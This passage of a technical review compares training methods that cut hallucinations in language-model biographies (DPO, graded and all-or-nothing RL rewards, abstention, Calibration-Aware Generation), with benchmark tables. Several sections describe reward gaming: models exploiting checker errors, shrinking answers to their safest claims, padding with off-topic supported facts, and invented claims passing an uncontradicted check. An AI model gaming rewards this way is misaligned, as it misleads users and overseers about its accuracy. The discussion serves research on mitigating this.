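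Selecting only famous people would still be a crude solution, because a famous person's biography can contain obscure facts. It could also lower accuracy by excluding facts that the model recalls only some of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, training only on facts that the model always recalled gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it recalled with some prompts but not others gave 43.6%. The selection also has to be repeated for each model, since a small model may be unable to recall a fact that a large one recalls easily.

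## Fine-tuning that rewards supported claims or withholds doubtful ones

Developers can train a model on biographies it wrote itself to avoid training it on facts it cannot recall. The model writes several biographies of the same person and a program scores them for accuracy, so nobody has to write or check sample answers. Training then makes the higher-scoring biographies more likely.

### Preferring the more accurate of two biographies

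Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tried this on 355 well-known people, 59 of whom they kept aside for testing. They sampled ten short biographies of each person and compared two ways of scoring them:

- **Supported claims.** The score is the biography's precision, as estimated by Min and colleagues' program.
- **The model's own confidence.** GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" for the claim that he plays the cello. Llama 1 7B, a small open model from Meta, answers the question 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

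The confidence score needs no source text, so a developer could use it for people without a Wikipedia article. But it measures only how consistently the model answers a question, and the published procedure does not check whether the biography gave the same answer. If a biography called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answered "cello" 19 times out of 20 when asked which instrument he plays, the false claim would score 0.95.

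The ten biographies of each person form 45 possible pairs. The researchers preferred the higher-scoring biography in each pair and discarded ties, so the 296 people in the training set gave at most 13,320 pairs.

Tian and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that Rafailov and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Let $y_w$ be the preferred biography and $y_l$ the rejected one. Write $q(y)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to a biography $y$, and $q_0(y)$ for the probability from a copy of the model saved before this training. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

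$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y_w)}{q_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{q(y_l)}{q_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much more probable the preferred biography has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second.

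At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred biography and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Cutting the rejected biography's probability to a quarter and leaving the preferred one's unchanged lowers the loss by the same amount. The rejected biography acts as negative feedback because making it less probable reduces the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term for rejected examples and only makes its training examples more probable.

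If both biographies start with the same words, those words contribute equally to the two fractions and cancel out. Training then acts on the text from the first difference onwards, perhaps starting at the birthplace. It does not separate the differences that made one biography more accurate from the rest, so errors found only in the preferred biography also become more likely. With many pairs per person, this effect should partly average out.

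The table gives the average number of claims that Min and colleagues' program counted in the test biographies. The baseline is the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on all the sampled biographies.

| Model and training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, baseline | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama 1 7B, DPO with supported claims | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
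| Llama 1 7B, DPO with confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, baseline | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO with supported claims | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO with confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

When the scores came from Wikipedia, errors fell by 69% for Llama 1 and 61% for Llama 2 while the number of correct claims rose, so the models did not become more accurate merely by writing less. Confidence scores reduced errors about as much, but the models also lost some correct claims. DPO also helped Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. With scores from Wikipedia, its errors fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography and its correct claims rose slightly.

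The same program scored the training pairs and the test biographies, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. To test this, the researchers paid people to check Llama 1's biographies against Wikipedia. These evaluators found that precision rose from 58.2% for the baseline to 84.6% after DPO, compared with 66.9% and 92.1% according to the program. The program's scores were about eight points too high both times, but the human checks confirmed the improvement.

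All 355 people were well known, so the experiment provides little evidence about obscure ones. A model that has learned a famous person's birthplace will get it right in some of its ten biographies and wrong in others, and the pairs then favour the right answer. If it has never learned the birthplace, it may give a different wrong answer in each biography, so no pair contains the correct one.

Lin and colleagues' FLAME experiments suggest that this difference matters. After similar training, Llama 2 7B made only 5% fewer unsupported claims when tested on people from all five popularity bands, compared with a 61% reduction in Tian's experiment. The training data and settings also differed, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

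### Transfer to other tasks

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on biographies makes a model more accurate in general or only in biographies. They used about 2,750 pairs of biographies for each of two models and took the names from a public ranking of popular people, so these results also concern famous subjects. The table shows percentages before and after DPO.

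| Task | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (precision) | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| Open-ended requests for information (precision) | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise (accuracy) | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Short factual questions (accuracy) | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |

Both models improved on biographies, making more correct claims and fewer errors. They improved less on other long answers and got worse at short factual questions. Llama 3 also lost 27 points on questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize).

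Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to training that changed the model's answers too little outside biographies. They compared each word of the trained Llama 2's answers with the word the original model ranked first at the same point. The two differed only about a third as often in open-ended answers as in biographies. This may explain the small gains on open-ended requests, but cannot explain Llama 3's losses on false premises, where the model's behaviour clearly changed.

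To fix this, they add pairs about single claims, which they call atomic preferences. They split the biographies into claims and ask the model several times whether each claim is true. If its answers vary, the model may have learned the fact but not recall it reliably. They then make a new pair from a right and a wrong answer to the question.

Adding about 2,060 such pairs to DPO raised Llama 2's biography precision from 87.4% to 88.1% but lowered Llama 3's from 91.9% to 90.7%. The biography test covered only 44 people, so neither change means much. The new pairs brought Llama 3's accuracy back up to 67.3% on false premises and 77.3% on short questions. Llama 3's average over the four tasks was 76.2%, still below its 78.2% before any of this training. Some other preference-training methods did better with the same pairs, and one raised the average to 81.9%.

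Llama 2's precision on biographies soon levelled off as the number of biography pairs grew, while its accuracy on short questions fell sharply.

### Rewards for accuracy

In Tian's and Yuan's experiments, the model wrote all the biographies before preference training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, so the feedback addresses its current errors. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each request, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

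The results depend heavily on the reward formula. Suppose the reward is precision alone, and a model could make ten claims about a person that are each 95% likely to be correct and ten more that are each 85% likely. The first ten have an expected precision of 95%, while all twenty together have 90%. Adding a claim less certain than the average lowers the expected reward, even if the claim is very probably true. The highest expected reward therefore goes to a biography with only the safest claims, perhaps a single sentence giving the person's profession.

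To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a graded reward with three parts. If an answer contains $T$ claims, $F$ of which the checker supports, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B$$

The first part is close to precision. The second grows with the number of supported claims, though each new claim adds less than the last. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third parts.

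The researchers added the third part because a model can make supported claims that have nothing to do with the request. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before each answer. Existing models that do this, called reasoning models, wrote less accurate biographies than similar models without reasoning. On the 183 people from the 2023 study, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 31.8%, compared with 39.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect that developers had concentrated on mathematics and programming when training such models.

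The next table covers the same 183 people, with VeriScore as the checker. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's biography to the original model's.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.9% | 10.3 | |
| Fine-tuned on its own most accurate answers | 36.5% | 8.9 | 56.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 46.6% | 12.1 | 48.3% |
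| The same, then reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 47.1% | 14.8 | 59.8% |

Reinforcement learning was only slightly more precise than DPO, but its biographies contained nearly three more supported claims. The precision figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 29 to 17 per biography. The main version did not use the second part of the reward ($\lambda=0$).

When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded a model for precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, averaged over six tests, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. They report that such training makes answers much shorter and less detailed, but their published comparison does not show this. The answers became less relevant, and GPT-4o preferred them only 43.5% of the time.

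The added 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. It limits a response with a single correct claim to a reward of 0.5, while one with 20 correct claims earns 0.95. In the twenty-claim example, the ten safest claims would earn 0.864 on average and all twenty would earn 0.857, so stopping after those ten gains almost nothing.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a checklist of facts prepared before training. It also rewards general quality and correct format, and penalizes excessive length.

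### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use an all-or-nothing reward. A checking model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1. They argue that a model can raise a graded reward by changing its style, such as by replacing details with vague, trivially true statements, and that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit.

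In principle, this reward favours brevity even more strongly than rewarding precision does. If errors are independent, the ten safest claims in the example have a 60% chance of all being correct, while all twenty have only a 12% chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour counteracts this pressure towards brevity. In a test of different penalty weights, the model still obtained the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers at 0.001, but not at 0.003. The right weight may vary between models, since the researchers used 0.001 for the 8B model in their main results.

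The table shows the hallucination rate in FActScore biographies, which here is 100% minus precision.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| DPO | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward for general quality, judged by a language model | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| Graded reward based on VeriScore | 61.1% | 51.7% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 46.5% | 45.8% |

Rewarding general quality made biographies slightly less accurate, much as preference training for helpfulness had done in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The all-or-nothing reward worked best at both model sizes. It reduced Qwen3 8B's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Unsupported claims fell by about three quarters, from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

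Qwen3 8B also learned to decline short questions selectively. After training, it replied "I don't know" to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about individual subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so training had not reduced the model's knowledge, and the questions it declined were mostly ones it would have gotten wrong.

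The reward has a loophole that matters most for obscure people. The checking model checks only for contradictions, so a claim about an invented prize gets the full reward if no document mentions the person's prizes. The researchers also discarded training requests for which they found fewer than three documents, which probably removed many little-known subjects. The loophole did not inflate the biography results, because the test counted every unsupported claim as an error, but it may have weakened the training where documents were scarce.

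### Training a model to leave out doubtful steps

Abstention training teaches a model to decline requests that it would probably get wrong. This is more direct than using a reward, which does not specify which parts of an answer to drop. However, declining to write a biography also withholds the facts that the model could have given correctly.

Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, withholds smaller pieces. It builds its training data from a reasoning model's own output:

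1. The model answers a request and writes out its reasoning.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step receives the label "reliable" if the supported share reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it depends only on reliable steps. It removes or softens the rest and adds nothing new.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

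The trained model then labels the reliability of its own steps as it writes, without using a search engine. When the researchers changed some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable", answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

As in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the right threshold depends on how much harm a false statement does. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best scores. A threshold of 0.4 implies that the penalty for a wrong step is only two thirds of the reward for a correct one, and a step can be labeled "reliable" even if 60% of its claims lack support. This suits a test that also rewards completeness, but a reader who might act on a false claim would want a stricter threshold.

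The table gives VeriScore's combined score for biographies and its two parts, precision and recall (here called coverage), as percentages.

| Model and training | Precision | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 30.7 | 65.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, abstention | 18.7 | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, graded reward | 29.7 | 65.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, all-or-nothing reward | 29.6 | 66.1 | 40.1 |
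| Qwen3 8B, Calibration-Aware Generation | 45.6 | 57.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 41.4 | 60.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstention | 33.1 | 38.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded reward | 44.2 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all-or-nothing reward | 44.3 | 78.6 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Calibration-Aware Generation | 52.2 | 77.0 | 61.1 |

Calibration-Aware Generation raised Qwen3 8B's precision by 15 points and lowered its coverage by 7, so the model left out some correct claims along with many unsupported ones. It raised both precision and coverage for Llama 3.1 8B. The two rewards raised Llama's coverage just as much, and the advantage of Calibration-Aware Generation over them is in precision.

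Abstention did badly partly because a refusal gets the same combined score as an entirely false biography. A reader who prefers no answer to a wrong one would rank the methods differently.

The reliability labels account for only part of Llama 3.1 8B's gain from 48.2 to 61.1. When the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers without the labels, it scored 55.7, so more than half of the gain remained. A second round of training, in which a larger model corrects a smaller one, made little difference to biography scores. It raised Qwen3 4B's score from 39.1 to 40.6 and left Qwen3 8B's almost unchanged.

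The results for the two rewards in *Only Say What You Know* conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. In their tests, the graded reward raised Qwen3 8B's precision from 23.8% to 48.3%, and the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 54.2%. In *Only Say What You Know*, neither reward improved that model's precision, and both lowered Qwen3 4B's combined score, from 35.3 to 32.0 with the graded reward and to 32.4 with the all-or-nothing reward.

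The two papers used different checkers, but an improvement of 25 or 30 points should be visible with either. Differences in training data or settings are a more likely cause of the disagreement, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to choices such as the strength of the penalty. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and each paper found its own method best. The ranking of these methods remains uncertain until an independent group repeats the comparison.

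Giving the models documents had a much larger effect than any of this training. With retrieved text in the prompt, Calibration-Aware Generation raised the combined score on biographies from 84.4 to 86.5 for Qwen3 8B and from 81.3 to 88.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training to withhold claims is therefore most useful when a model has to write from memory.

### Asking for a chosen level of accuracy

Prompting and fine-tuning are hard to compare across papers that use different models and biography subjects. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same model, Mistral 7B, with the 183 people from the 2023 study. The user asks for a biography and states a target, such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident." The biography meets the target if Wikipedia supports at least that percentage of its claims.

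To create training data, the researchers had the model write biographies of 500 other people. GPT-4 split them into claims, and Mistral rated its confidence in each claim by judging whether it was true or false. A program then removed the claims with the lowest confidence until the rest met the target, and GPT-4 combined the remaining claims into a new text. This is similar to filtering a finished biography, except that the fine-tuned model learns to leave the claims out as it writes.

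The table shows the percentage of biographies that met each target.

| | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Target stated in the prompt, after fine-tuning | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Stating the target had no benefit without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the improvement at the 80% target was small, about 34 biographies compared with 29, and could be due to chance. The improvement at the 100% target was clear, from no entirely supported biographies to about 43. But more than three quarters of the biographies still contained at least one unsupported claim when the user had asked for none.

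More biographies met the 100% target than the 90% target. Since a biography without errors satisfies both, a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%. The model had evidently learned to be more cautious at the strictest setting, but not to aim for a particular percentage.

Fine-tuning also let the model make more claims, counting both correct and incorrect ones, at the same precision, but Gong and colleagues describe this difference as small. Most of the benefit therefore came from reaching levels of precision that the prompt alone never produced.

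Of these studies, this one compares the two approaches most directly, but it is a weak test of prompting because it used one awkwardly worded instruction and a small model from 2023. The paper states that frontier models also fail to follow such targets, but it publishes results only for Mistral 7B. A newer model, or a prompt that asked for a few well-established facts, might do better.

The training data also contained few examples of what to do when the model has almost no correct information about someone. Ten targets for each of 500 people would have given 5,000 examples, but the researchers obtained only 3,698 because they left out cases where removing claims could not bring a biography up to the target. The missing quarter probably consists largely of strict targets for people about whom Mistral had few correct claims, where a refusal would have been the right answer.

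### Results by popularity

The studies by Tian, Yuan, Gong, and the two teams led by Chen do not split their main biography results by popularity band, and neither does *Only Say What You Know*. Their averages therefore do not show whether training narrows the gap between famous and obscure people. Splitting the results for the experiments on the 183 people would take little work, since Min and colleagues had already sorted those people into bands and the researchers have the biographies.

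In the best of these results, the all-or-nothing reward left Qwen3 8B with 98% of its supported claims and 24% of its unsupported ones. To estimate roughly what this could mean for each group, the table applies these shares to 30-claim biographies with the precision that human annotators found for ChatGPT in the highest and lowest bands.

| | Best-known people | Least-known people |
|---|---|---|
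| Supported claims | 24.0 → 23.5 | 4.8 → 4.7 |
| Unsupported claims | 6.0 → 1.4 | 25.2 → 5.9 |
| Precision | 80% → 94% | 16% → 44% |

Precision would nearly triple for the least-known people, but more than half of the remaining claims about them would still be unsupported. This calculation assumes that training removes the same share of errors in both groups. The share could be larger for obscure people, because Cheang and colleagues found that a model's internal signals reveal pure guesses more clearly than false associations. It could also be smaller, because a checker that finds no documents about a person has little basis for rewarding one biography over another.
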